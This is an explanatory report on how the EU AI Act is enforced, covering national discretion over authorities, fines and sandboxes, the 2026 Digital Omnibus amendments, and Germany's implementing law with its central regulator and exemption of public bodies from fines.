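# National discretion and uneven enforcement under the EU AI Act

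## How the EU AI Act is enforced

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers AI systems, meaning machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the large models on which many of them run. The same text applies in all 27 member states, but authorities that each state appoints under its own laws do most of the checking and punishing. The European Commission, the EU's executive, does the rest. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's heaviest duties and widened the Commission's share of enforcement.

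### Why a directly applicable law needs national ones

An EU regulation binds companies from the day it applies. Unlike a directive, the EU's other main kind of law, it does not need national parliaments to turn it into national law first. The European Parliament and Council wanted one text because, as they warned in the preamble to the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), diverging national rules could fragment the single market. They also ruled out national restrictions on developing, marketing or using AI systems unless the Act explicitly authorises them.

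The Act relies on member states to enforce its rules on companies. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 70* page, each state must designate enforcement authorities. Article 99 requires each state to set penalties, which may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. An authority also needs powers under national law before it can search an office or fine a firm, and the firm needs a court in which to appeal. National administrative law governs much of this, and it differs from one state to the next. A company that sells a banned system in a state with no implementing law therefore still breaks EU law, but there may be no authority there with the power to fine it.

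### What the Act regulates, and whom

The Act sorts AI systems into four tiers of risk, which *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, labels unacceptable, high, transparency and minimal. Systems with unacceptable risks are illegal, such as apps built to make realistic nude images of real people without their consent. High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, or a safety component of one, and the product requires a third-party assessment. A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists these sensitive uses, which include remote biometric identification, recruitment and the administration of justice. Transparency duties cover synthetic images, for example, which their makers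 must mark as artificial. The many remaining systems are minimal-risk, and the Act hardly regulates them.

Duties attach to roles, and the definitions matter because they decide which authority a company will meet. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the ones now in force:

- A **provider** develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. Giving it away free makes no difference.
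- A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. Public bodies count.
- A **general-purpose AI model** can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build it into many different systems. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models are familiar cases.

The Act can apply to companies based outside the EU. A provider in California is covered once it places a system on the EU market, and so is a foreign deployer if people in the EU use the system's output. The main exclusions are for military, defence and national security uses and for scientific research.

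### Checks before sale and after it

The AI Act's enforcement system comes from EU product-safety law. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (Lewis, Lasek-Markey et al., 2025) explains that the drafters adopted the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common scheme for product rules. Under that scheme, products are assessed before they go on sale, and national authorities police the market afterwards.

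Who first assesses a system depends on how it came to be classed as high-risk. For most Annex III systems, the provider does the assessment alone. It manages the risks, documents the design and the data, provides for human oversight, tests accuracy and security, and then certifies its own compliance. Lewis and colleagues name remote biometric identification as the exception, because it involves an outside certifier. A provider can also conclude that its Annex III system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must then write down its reasoning, which a national authority can ask to see, and register the system in an EU database.

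For Annex I systems, the assessment that product law already requires must also cover the AI requirements. This assessment often involves a notified body, an independent organisation officially approved to examine products. But some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Parliament and Council confirmed in the Digital Omnibus that adding a high-risk AI component does not by itself remove this option. The manufacturer must also follow standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

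All but one of those standards are still in development. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed a deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026. The Act states its requirements in general terms, and a provider that meets a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Without one, each national authority has to decide for itself what level of accuracy or oversight is adequate. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus presents timely standards and guidance as a way to limit "divergent interpretation and uneven application of the rules".

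Market surveillance begins once a system is on sale or in use. The provider must keep monitoring its performance, and the deployer must follow the instructions. If a national authority suspects a breach, it can obtain the technical documentation and even the code. It can then order corrections, take the system off the market or impose a penalty. Most Annex III providers certify themselves, so this authority will often be the first outsider to examine the system, and a state that understaffs it weakens the main independent check.

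Lewis and colleagues doubt that the enforcement system the AI Act borrows from product-safety law will fit it smoothly. Product-safety law protects health and safety, with separate rules for each sector's products. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as freedom from discrimination, and applies to a technology used in every sector. They consider it an open question what part a market surveillance authority will play in deciding that a system has violated somebody's rights. The worry is fair, because an inspector who knows how to test a machine has no obvious method for testing a recruitment tool for unfairness.

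### The authorities and what they can do

Every member state must have at least one notifying authority and at least one market surveillance authority, and it may divide the tasks among several organisations. The notifying authority deals with assessment before sale. It examines the organisations that want to certify AI systems, not the systems themselves. It approves the organisations that qualify, reports them to the Commission and the other member states, and monitors them afterwards. An organisation becomes a notified body once the authority has reported it.

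The market surveillance authority oversees AI systems and the companies behind them. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can monitor systems remotely, inspect data sets and source code, demand corrective measures and enforce the rules through penalties. Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to it. One market surveillance authority in each state is also the single point of contact for the public, the Commission and other states. In certain fields, such as finance and law enforcement, a separate authority may do the surveillance. Equality bodies and others that protect fundamental rights can get a system's documentation through the market surveillance authority when they need it for their work.

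Article 70 requires all the designated authorities to act independently and impartially. It also requires states to give them adequate money and enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and product standards. It sets no minimum budget or headcount.

The AI Office, which is legally part of the Commission, enforces the Act at EU level. It alone enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models, and the Digital Omnibus gave it exclusive competence over certain AI systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own model. Member states enforce everything else. For example, an employer might buy a recruitment tool from a software firm that built it on another company's language model. Once the high-risk rules apply, the AI Office will supervise the model's maker, while national authorities will supervise the software firm and the employer.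 A complaint about a rejected job application could therefore involve three companies and at least two enforcers.

The European Artificial Intelligence Board, or AI Board, coordinates the national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Article 65* page, each member state sends one representative, and one of these representatives chairs the Board. The AI Office provides the secretariat and attends without a vote. One standing sub-group brings together the market surveillance authorities, and another the notifying authorities. The Board can issue opinions and recommendations, including on enforcement, but the Act's preamble, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 149* page, describes its tasks as advisory. *EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm CMS, also says that the Board has no enforcement powers. If two national authorities interpret the same duty in opposite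 ways, the Board can publish an opinion on which is right, but the authority that disagrees does not have to follow it. The European Data Protection Board, its counterpart in data protection, can settle such a dispute with a binding decision.

### The timetable as amended

The Act takes effect in stages. These are the dates after the Digital Omnibus. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* also gives most of them.

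| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy duties and the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models; deadline for states to designate authorities and adopt penalty rules |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties; start of most enforcement, national and EU |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material; end of the transition period for marking the output of older generative systems |
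| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for each state to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme for testing AI systems before sale |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for Annex I high-risk systems |

The original prohibitions applied from February 2025, but for a year and a half there was little means of enforcing them. The chapter on penalties applied from August 2025, and nearly all of the chapter on market surveillance applied only from August 2026. Many member states were also late. Marcelin reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list of single points of contact covered eight of the 27.

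Governments that missed the deadline helped to delay the high-risk rules across the whole Union, including in states that had met it. Under the original timetable, the Annex III duties would have started in August 2026 and the Annex I duties a year later. The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons for the postponement: missing standards and the delay in setting up national authorities.

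As of December 2026, no authority could have enforced a high-risk duty, because none of those duties applies yet. Authorities have had at most four months to enforce the transparency duties, and the newest prohibitions took effect only days ago. Any claim that one country is strict and another lax about high-risk AI is therefore a prediction based on the design of their laws, their budgets or their conduct in other fields.

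The number of cases will not jump in December 2027 either, because a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt from the Act's high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. If one unit was sold in time, later units of the same type and model are also exempt, so a provider that launches in November 2027 can keep selling an unchanged product. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

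### Divergence and arbitrage

Enforcement divergence occurs when authorities in different states treat the same conduct differently under the same EU rule. It is distinct from regulatory arbitrage, in which a company arranges its business so that a more lenient authority or rule applies to it.

Enforcement can diverge between member states without leading to arbitrage. Suppose two furniture shops in different member states each run an advert with a deep fake of a footballer and leave out the label that the Act requires. One shop gets a fine and the other gets a warning letter. The fined shop has reason to resent the difference, but neither owner picked a location with the regulator in mind, and neither would move a shop to another country over an advert. For arbitrage, a company would have to know which authority is lenient, be able to bring itself under that authority, and gain more from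 doing so than the move costs.

People cite the one-stop-shop of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as the precedent. It makes the authority in the state where a company has its main EU establishment the lead authority for the company's cross-border cases, so a company choosing where to put its headquarters is in effect also choosing its regulator.

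## What the Act leaves member states to decide

The Act sets the duties and the maximum fines, but member states have a great deal of say over enforcement. Each state chooses and funds its enforcement authorities and decides how they punish companies that break the rules. States have little say over which AI systems are lawful, though they may adopt stricter rules in a few fields, such as employment and policing.

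### The limit on national rules

The Act's main legal basis is Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), which allows the EU to replace differing national laws with common ones so that trade can cross borders freely. Some governments had already explored their own AI rules (preamble, on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 3* page). Under Recital 1, member states may now restrict AI systems only where the Act explicitly authorises it (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

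A national parliament therefore cannot add to the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. It could not, for example, classify dating apps as high-risk and require their providers to obtain a certificate. Many EU directives permit such additions, which lawyers call gold-plating, but the AI Act allows them only in the fields it names. Member states can also legislate where the Act does not apply, as with national security.

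General national law continues to apply alongside the Act. For example, the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, explains that the new ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent does not stop a state from prosecuting the same conduct as a crime, and that victims keep their national remedies for protecting their image and privacy. The boundary between general law and regulation of AI systems is not always clear. A state can probably ban the publication of fraudulent deep fakes, because that regulates what people do, but it probably cannot require every image generator to refuse requests for politicians' faces, because that would regulate AI systems.

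Most of the member states' responsibilities under the Act are administrative. Kai Zenner, then a policy adviser in the European Parliament, counted 88 national responsibilities in his list *The AI Act* (2024). Of these, 55 are enforcement activities, such as receiving notifications from companies, and eight concern later evaluation. The other 25 cover setting up institutions and making or supporting new rules. Only three of those 25 let a state choose how strictly to regulate the use of AI: live facial recognition by police, biometric identification from recordings, and AI at work. The list predates the Digital Omnibus, which added an option on testing certain products.

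### The fine ceilings

Article 99 sets three maximum fines. Each is either a fixed sum or a share of the offender's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, and the size of the company determines which applies.

| Breach | Maximum | Large company | Small mid-cap | Small or medium-sized company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices (Article 5) | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Higher of the two | Higher of the two | Lower of the two |
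| Listed duties, including those of providers, deployers and notified bodies, and the transparency rules | €15 million or 3% | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to an authority or notified body | €7.5 million or 1% | Higher | Lower | Lower |

Small and medium-sized companies broadly have fewer than 250 employees, and small mid-caps fewer than 750. The Digital Omnibus gave small mid-caps the lower ceiling on fines for most breaches, but not for prohibited practices. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €50 million risks a fine of at most €3.5 million for a prohibited practice. If it outgrows that category, the maximum rises to €35 million, even if its turnover has not changed.

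Under the Act, a breach "shall be subject to" fines of up to these amounts. On the natural reading, each state must let its enforcers impose fines up to the full amount and cannot allow higher ones. The Act sets no minimum fine.

It does list ten factors for deciding whether to fine and how much, which Osborne Clarke reproduce in their consolidated text. They include:

- the gravity and duration of the breach, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered
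- the company's size, turnover and market share
- whether it acted intentionally or negligently
- whether it reported the breach itself, cooperated and tried to limit the harm
- any money it gained or saved
- fines it has already received for the same conduct, including from market surveillance authorities elsewhere

The Act attaches no weights to these factors, so one authority can start from turnover and another from the harm done, and both will comply with Article 99. States must take account of the Commission's guidelines when they apply their penalty rules, but calculating a fine is not among the seven subjects that Article 96 lists for guidelines. The Commission could still issue guidance on it because the list is not exhaustive.

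### What states decide about penalties

The ceilings on fines cover only the duties listed in Article 99. That list omits the Article 4 duty to support AI literacy, meaning that staff understand the systems they work with. It also omits the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which public bodies and certain companies must complete before they use some high-risk systems, and the conditions in Article 60 for testing high-risk systems on the public. Each state chooses the penalties for breaches of these provisions, provided that they are effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

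Where the AI Office supervises a system, it can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for infringing any applicable provision, including those that Article 99 does not list. A company that ignores the AI literacy obligation therefore faces that maximum if the AI Office supervises it, whereas national law determines the penalty if a national authority does.

States also choose the kinds of penalty. Article 99(1) now explicitly mentions administrative fines, whereas the earlier wording, as Zenner summarised it, mentioned only warnings and non-monetary measures. The Act does not define non-monetary measures, so a state might, for instance, publish offenders' names or temporarily exclude them from public contracts.

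Member states also appear able to impose criminal penalties. In the preamble to the Digital Omnibus, the European Union accepts that states may, under Article 99(1), lay down "penalties of a criminal nature" for prohibited practices. If the same conduct is also an offence under ordinary criminal law, the state must respect *ne bis in idem*, the rule against trying or punishing anyone twice for the same thing. The phrase "penalties of a criminal nature" also covers some heavy administrative fines, because EU courts treat them as criminal. It does not require any state to imprison offenders, and it does not settle how far a state may go in doing so.

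Article 99 also sets no time limit for national authorities to act and does not provide for daily charges, so both depend on national law. The AI Office, by contrast, has five years to act, counted from the end of the infringement if it is continuing. It can also charge a company up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to comply with certain decisions.

Article 99(8) requires each member state to decide how far its own public authorities can be fined. A state can exempt them from fines entirely, as Germany has chosen to do. This choice matters more than it would under most product laws because many of the uses listed in Annex III, such as policing, border control and the award of welfare benefits, are largely or wholly the work of public bodies. Regulators can still order an exempt body to correct a system or stop using it. The European Data Protection Supervisor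 can fine the EU's own institutions up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice and €750,000 for other breaches.

Under Article 99(9), a state whose legal system requires it may have courts impose the fines instead of the regulator, as Denmark has long done in data protection. The arrangement must have an "equivalent effect", but a regulator that must go to court has to prove its case to a judge, rather than convince its own decision-makers, before the company pays anything. Every state must provide a judicial remedy against penalties, under its own procedure.

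An example shows how wide the range is. Suppose a hotel-booking company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion puts a telephone agent into service under its own name, built on another firm's model. The voice is convincing, and for three months nobody tells callers that they are speaking to a machine, which breaches the transparency rules in Article 50. Some 200,000 people call, none of them loses money, and the company fixes the fault a week after the authority writes to it. The maximum fine is €30 million, because 3% of its turnover is more than €15 million.

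An authority whose national law favours warnings for first offences could close the case with a letter. Another could fine the company €40,000, giving most weight to the quick repair and the lack of damage. A third could start from the turnover and the number of callers and set the fine at €3 million. Article 99 does not rule out even €30 million, although a court would probably find that disproportionate unless the authority could show that the company had set out to deceive people.

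A fine that is too high is easier to challenge than one that is too low. The company can go to court over a fine it considers too high. The Act lets callers complain to the authority but gives them no right to challenge a penalty that is too low. The Commission could take a state to court if its penalties as a whole were too weak to deter anyone, but that would be a slow way to correct a single lenient decision.

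### Who enforces, and how independently

Article 70 requires each member state to have at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, and lets it decide whether to have more. A state can build a new agency, give the work to one existing regulator or divide it among a dozen. Zenner notes that any kind of public entity qualifies and suggests competition, data protection and cybersecurity agencies. These choices are likely to affect how an authority assesses a case, since a telecoms regulator and a data protection authority bring different experience to a complaint about a recruitment tool.

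The rules for notifying authorities are tighter. Article 28 bars them from selling consultancy and from having conflicts of interest with the bodies they approve. The officials who assess an applicant may not also decide whether to approve it. A state may leave the assessment and monitoring to its national accreditation body, the organisation that already checks the competence of testing laboratories and certifiers.

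The Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and staff but lets each state judge what is adequate. States must review their authorities' needs every year, and every two years they must report to the Commission on the resources provided and whether they are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, which can make recommendations. By August 2028 the Commission must also publish an evaluation that covers national resources and penalties, and a year later it must consider whether the EU needs an agency to make up for failings in enforcement. A government that underfunds its authority could therefore face nothing more than criticism for several years.

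National authorities may also give companies guidance on the Act. They must take the advice of the Board and the Commission into account, but they do not need approval to publish their guidance. Two authorities could therefore give companies different advice on the same duty before either has opened a case.

How independent the authorities must be is disputed. Article 70(1) requires them to "exercise their powers independently, impartially and without bias", and their members to avoid anything incompatible with their duties. One reading is that this protects decisions in individual cases, so a ministry department could do the job if nobody interfered with its findings. A stricter reading would require an authority entirely outside the government.

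Other parts of the Act favour the looser reading. The experts on its scientific panel, who advise the AI Office, may "neither seek nor take instructions from anyone", a phrase that Article 70 lacks. For AI used by police, border agencies and courts, Article 74(8) requires the supervisor to be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions under the EU's directive on police data. Those conditions include complete independence, freedom from outside influence, and protection of members from dismissal. Article 74(8) would add little if Article 70 already required all this.

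The stricter reading also has support. Article 70 lists independence separately from impartiality, so independence should mean more than fairness towards the parties. Its stated purpose is objectivity, which is hard to secure when the official handling a case answers to a minister who wants the company to invest. In 2010 the EU's Court of Justice held that German government oversight of data protection authorities broke EU law, but the law in that case required "complete independence". On the wording alone, the looser reading is stronger, though it would still be a breach for a minister to dictate the result of an investigation. The question matters in practice because Italy relies on government agencies and Hungary on a minister.

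For some fields the Act names a default supervisor:

- **Regulated products.** The authority that already polices a product, such as a toy or a medical device, also polices the high-risk AI in it. A state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination with the sector's own.
- **Banks and insurers.** The financial supervisor oversees high-risk AI that is directly connected with financial services. Here too, a state may choose another authority if the two coordinate.
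- **Police, borders, justice and elections.** A state may choose between the data protection authority and a body of equal independence, but it may not go below that standard. The supervisor must not interfere with judges' work in court.

When the Act requires an outside assessment of a biometric system for police, immigration or asylum services, the market surveillance authority for these systems acts as the notified body. It may later have to investigate a system that it approved.

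By November 2024, states also had to publish a list of the bodies that protect fundamental rights under EU law. These bodies get documentation through the market surveillance authority, and if it is not enough, Article 77 lets them ask that authority to organise a technical test. The Digital Omnibus removed wording that had limited their access to the uses in Annex III. It also requires the authority to respond "without undue delay" but sets no fixed deadline. An equality body investigating a biased hiring tool will therefore depend on another agency's staffing, unless other laws let it question the company directly.

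### Sandboxes and tests on the public

Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox by 2 August 2027. It can build one alone, share one with other states or join an existing one, as long as its own companies get equivalent coverage. It may also set up regional and local sandboxes. The state must provide enough resources, but it decides how many companies to admit and which industries to concentrate on, within the common principles the Commission has to adopt.

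Those principles are supposed to keep the national schemes alike. Under Article 58 they must cover who may take part, how companies apply and leave, the terms they accept, and the role of data protection authorities. Applicants must get an answer within three months, and small companies normally pay nothing. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith are exempt from fines under the Act. Participation in one state's sandbox must carry the same legal effects throughout the EU. Other authorities must take the final report "positively into account", so a generous sandbox in one country can help a company elsewhere. Spain has the most experience of running a sandbox.

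A company can also test a high-risk system on real people outside a sandbox for six months, with one possible six-month extension. The market surveillance authority must approve the plan. If it does not reply within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in states whose law does not recognise approval by silence. A company that receives no reply could therefore start its trial in one country but have to keep waiting in another.

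Under the new Article 60a, each state can also decide whether to allow real-world tests of high-risk AI outside a sandbox in products covered by the laws in Section B of Annex I. These products include cars, trains, aircraft and now machinery. A state that allows such tests must adopt a framework, alone or with other states, and notify the Commission of it before using it. The framework must require a testing plan, make somebody accountable for the trial and keep most of the safeguards that apply to other tests. The authorities must also remove practical obstacles, including those to using public infrastructure. One state could therefore be obliged to help a developer test driverless lorries while a neighbouring state has no such scheme.

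### Work, policing and national security

**Employment.** Article 2(11) allows national laws that are "more favourable to workers" in protecting their rights when employers use AI. States may also encourage or allow collective agreements that do the same. No state may give workers less protection than the Act does. For example, Article 26 requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. A national law could also require the representatives' consent.

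The permission concerns employers' use of AI, so it would support a ban on employers using a monitoring tool more easily than a ban on selling it. It is less clear whether "workers" includes people who have only applied for a job, although Annex III treats recruitment as a high-risk use.

**Live biometric identification by police.** Article 5 bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, which usually means cameras that compare passing faces with a watch list. A state can lift the ban for three purposes:

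- searching for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists, if the maximum sentence in that state is at least four years

Police may not use the technology in this way until their state has passed a law allowing it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 37* page confirms that a state can decline to allow such use at all, or allow it for only some of these purposes. The sentencing condition adds a less visible difference between states. Because they punish crimes differently, the same offence may justify a live search in one country and not in its neighbour.

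A state that opts in must keep the Act's safeguards. A judge or an independent administrative authority must approve each use, and in an emergency the police must request approval within 24 hours. The police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights, and they must notify the market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. Nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based on a match alone. The state writes the detailed procedure, chooses who gives the approval and may add restrictions. It must send its rules to the Commission within 30 days of adopting them.

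**Identification from recordings.** Searching stored footage for a face is legal by default, and states may only tighten the rules. From December 2027, police searching for a particular suspect or convicted person will need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. They will not need it to make a first identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts linked to the offence. A state that passes no law on the subject will therefore allow searches of recordings, but live searches will remain banned. These distinctions already matter in practice because of Hungary's facial recognition law.

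**National security.** The Act does not affect the states' powers over national security, and it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence service. Its main limit is the word "exclusively". A face-recognition system that an intelligence service uses only to find foreign spies is outside the Act, but if the police borrow it to look for shoplifters, the Act applies to that use. States decide in the first instance what their security requires, so an authority may struggle to find out that a system has a second use.

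### Products governed by their own laws

The Act divides the product laws in Annex I into two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply directly. For products in Section B, which include vehicles, railways, ships' equipment and aircraft, almost none of the Act applies directly. Instead, the EU has to write the AI requirements into each sector's law, and that sector's authorities then enforce them.

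The Digital Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B because, according to the European Union, the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation overlapped. The Commission must now add AI requirements to machinery law. These must provide the same level of protection as the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028.

This gives states more discretion over penalties. Article 99 does not apply to high-risk AI in Section B products, so its fine ceilings do not apply. The maker of an industrial robot with an unsafe AI component will face the penalties each state sets under machinery law. Before the change, it would have faced a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover in every member state.

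### Fixed and open parts, rule by rule

| Rule | Fixed by the Act | Open to each state |
|---|---|---|
| National restrictions on AI | None unless the Act authorises them | General law, and fields outside the Act |
| Fines for listed breaches (Article 99(3) to (6a)) | Three ceilings; ten factors | The amount in each case, down to no fine |
| Other breaches (Article 99(1)) | Penalties must be effective, proportionate and dissuasive | Type and size of penalty |
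| Fines on public bodies (Article 99(8)) | The state must have a rule | Full fines, reduced fines or none |
| Who imposes fines (Article 99(9)) | Equivalent effect; access to a court | Courts or other bodies |
| Authorities (Articles 28 and 70) | At least one of each kind; independence; adequate resources | Number, type, budget and staff |
| Products and finance (Article 74(3), (6) and (7)) | Existing sector authority by default | Another authority, with coordination |
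| Police, borders, justice and elections (Article 74(8)) | Independence equal to a data protection authority's | Which body meets that standard |
| Fundamental rights bodies (Article 77) | Access to documents through the market surveillance authority | How well that authority is staffed to respond |
| Sandboxes (Articles 57 and 58) | One by 2 August 2027; common principles | Alone or shared; size and focus |
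| Tests of Section B products (Article 60a) | Testing plan and safeguards | Whether to allow them |
| AI at work (Article 2(11)) | The Act's protections as a minimum | Stronger protection for workers |
| Live police biometrics (Article 5) | Banned by default; three possible purposes; approval of each use | Whether to allow it, for which purposes, and extra limits |
| Biometric searches of recordings (Article 26(10)) | Authorisation, with an exception for first identification | Stricter rules only |
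| National security (Article 2(3)) | Exempt if the use is exclusively for that purpose | All rules on exempt systems |
| Vehicles, aircraft, machinery and other Section B products (Article 2(2)) | AI requirements set through sector law | Penalties, within the limits of sector law |

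## Germany: one central regulator and no fines for public bodies

Germany's implementing law entered into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the deadline for naming authorities and setting penalties. The law firm Heuking's *German Implementation Act for the AI Regulation (KI-MIG)* (2026) dates the first draft to September 2025, after that deadline. The federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt, published the final text on 28 July 2026 as the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Its main part is the KI-MIG, the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act, which names the authorities, gives them powers and sets some of the fines.

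### No added duties, and a late register

In the bill that the Bundestag (the federal parliament) printed in 2026, the government promised to implement the AI Act with little bureaucracy and in a way that favours innovation. *The German AI Act Implementing Law* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, concludes that the KI-MIG adds no substantive duties for providers or deployers beyond those in the AI Act.

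A late amendment seems to contradict this. Section 20 requires providers to enter high-risk AI for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supply, in a non-public register before they market it. Federal bodies must also register before they use such a system, but public bodies of the Länder, the 16 federal states, are exempt.

However, the claim of no gold-plating holds, because Article 49(5) of the AI Act already requires national registration of these systems. The parliamentary committee that added the register gave this as its reason in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). Germany chose who must register and what they must disclose, but it largely copied the rules for the EU's own database. The KI-MIG sets no fine for failing to register and no start date for the duty, which presumably begins with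 the other high-risk duties in December 2027.

### Who supervises what

The default authority is the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which already regulates telecoms, energy and railways. It is also Germany's single point of contact and its central complaints office, and it will run the national sandbox. Other authorities take over in particular fields:

| AI system or user | Supervisor |
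|---|---|
| Toys, lifts, medical devices and other products in Section A of Annex I | The federal or Land authority that already polices the product |
| AI directly connected with regulated financial activity | BaFin, the federal financial supervisor, for the firms it oversees |
| High-risk AI for law enforcement, borders, justice and elections | An independent chamber at the Network Agency |
| Any AI that a Land's public bodies supply or use | An authority that the Land chooses |
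| AI that federal tax authorities use to administer taxes | The Network Agency, if the Finance Ministry agrees |
| AI that media companies use for journalism or advertising | An authority under Land law, with separate rules for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle |
| Everything else | The Network Agency |

One company can therefore have several supervisors. If a bank uses AI to score loan applicants and to sort job applicants, BaFin supervises the first system and the Network Agency the second. The Bundesrat, the upper house representing the Länder governments, wanted BaFin to cover more of what banks do with AI. The government replied in *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (Bundestag, 2026) that BaFin would then need expertise far outside finance. The government kept the product regulators because it thinks nobody can judge the risk of an AI component separately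 from the product around it.

The government considered a single authority for all AI but objected mainly that there was no time to negotiate one before the EU deadline, according to the Bundestag's printed version of the bill. That is a weak reason, since by the bill's own account the deadline had been August 2025.

The digital industry association Bitkom called the plan to put the Network Agency at the centre of a group of authorities pragmatic. But the umbrella body of the chambers of commerce, DIHK (2026), found the rules on supervision partly opaque.

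A Coordination and Competence Centre at the Network Agency is supposed to keep enforcement consistent across authorities. It gives them expertise on request, offers training and works towards uniform answers to legal questions, but it cannot tell them how to decide a case.

### Fines

For breaches that Article 99 of the AI Act lists, the Act's own ceilings apply, up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Section 15 of the KI-MIG adds a tier of up to €50,000 for breaches of four other articles:

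- **Article 21:** a provider does not give an authority the information, documents or logs it has requested.
- **Article 27:** a deployer does not carry out a required fundamental rights impact assessment, update it or report the results.
- **Article 45:** a notified body does not pass on required information, for example about certificates it has refused.
- **Article 86:** a deployer does not explain a decision to the person affected, where the decision relied on certain high-risk systems.

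The list of offences is short. It omits the duty to support AI literacy and the conditions for testing high-risk systems on the public, although the Act leaves penalties for both to the member states. Germany therefore has no fine for either breach, though authorities can still use their other powers. The offence under Article 27 will also apply to fewer deployers than it seems to, because many of those that must do the assessment are public bodies, which Germany does not fine.

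The offence under Article 21 overlaps with the Act's own penalties. A provider that sends an authority a misleading document can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover under Article 99, but one that sends nothing may face a fine of at most €50,000, which would give providers a reason not to respond. An authority could avoid this by treating the refusal as a breach of the provider's general duty to demonstrate compliance on request, which carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

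Section 15 also refers to the AI Act as it stood on 13 June 2024, before the Digital Omnibus. If the EU rewrites one of the four articles, the German offence will probably keep the old wording until the Bundestag updates it.

Section 16 exempts the large fines from two provisions of the Regulatory Offences Act, the general German law on administrative fines. One makes a company's liability depend on an offence by a manager or representative. The other governs the amount of a fine, halving the maximum for negligence and letting an authority exceed the maximum to take away the profit from the offence. An authority can therefore fine the company directly and must set the amount by the factors in Article 99.

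Both provisions still apply to the €50,000 tier. A negligent breach there costs at most €25,000, unless the company profited by more.

Simmons & Simmons point out that Germany's Federal Court of Justice has accepted an effective compliance system as a reason to reduce a fine, but under provisions that no longer apply to the large fines. An authority could probably still reduce a fine for this reason under Article 99, since its factors include the technical and organisational measures a company has taken.

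If a company contests a large fine, the case goes to the public prosecutor and then to the criminal division of an ordinary court. The prosecutor may drop the case only if the authority that imposed the fine agrees, so a prosecutor with little interest in AI cannot quietly abandon the authority's work.

### Can a state exempt its public bodies?

Section 17(2) rules out fines against federal, Land and municipal bodies, whether under the AI Act or the €50,000 tier. Suppose a private employment agency and a city's personnel department use the same tool to rank applicants, and neither provides the human oversight the Act requires. Once the high-risk rules apply, the agency will risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, while the city will risk only an order to stop or correct its use of the tool.

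Even that order takes longer, because the market surveillance authority must first notify the body that oversees the city and give it a chance to comment. The authority can skip this step in an emergency, unless the offender is a law enforcement agency.

Whether the exemption is lawful depends on the wording of Article 99(8), which tells states to lay down "to what extent" authorities may fine public bodies. The equivalent provision of the GDPR lets states decide "whether and to what extent". Simmons & Simmons set out the argument that the EU's legislators had the GDPR wording available and left out "whether", so states may limit the fines but not abolish them. The Act's purpose lends this argument some support, because penalties must be dissuasive and public bodies run many high-risk systems.

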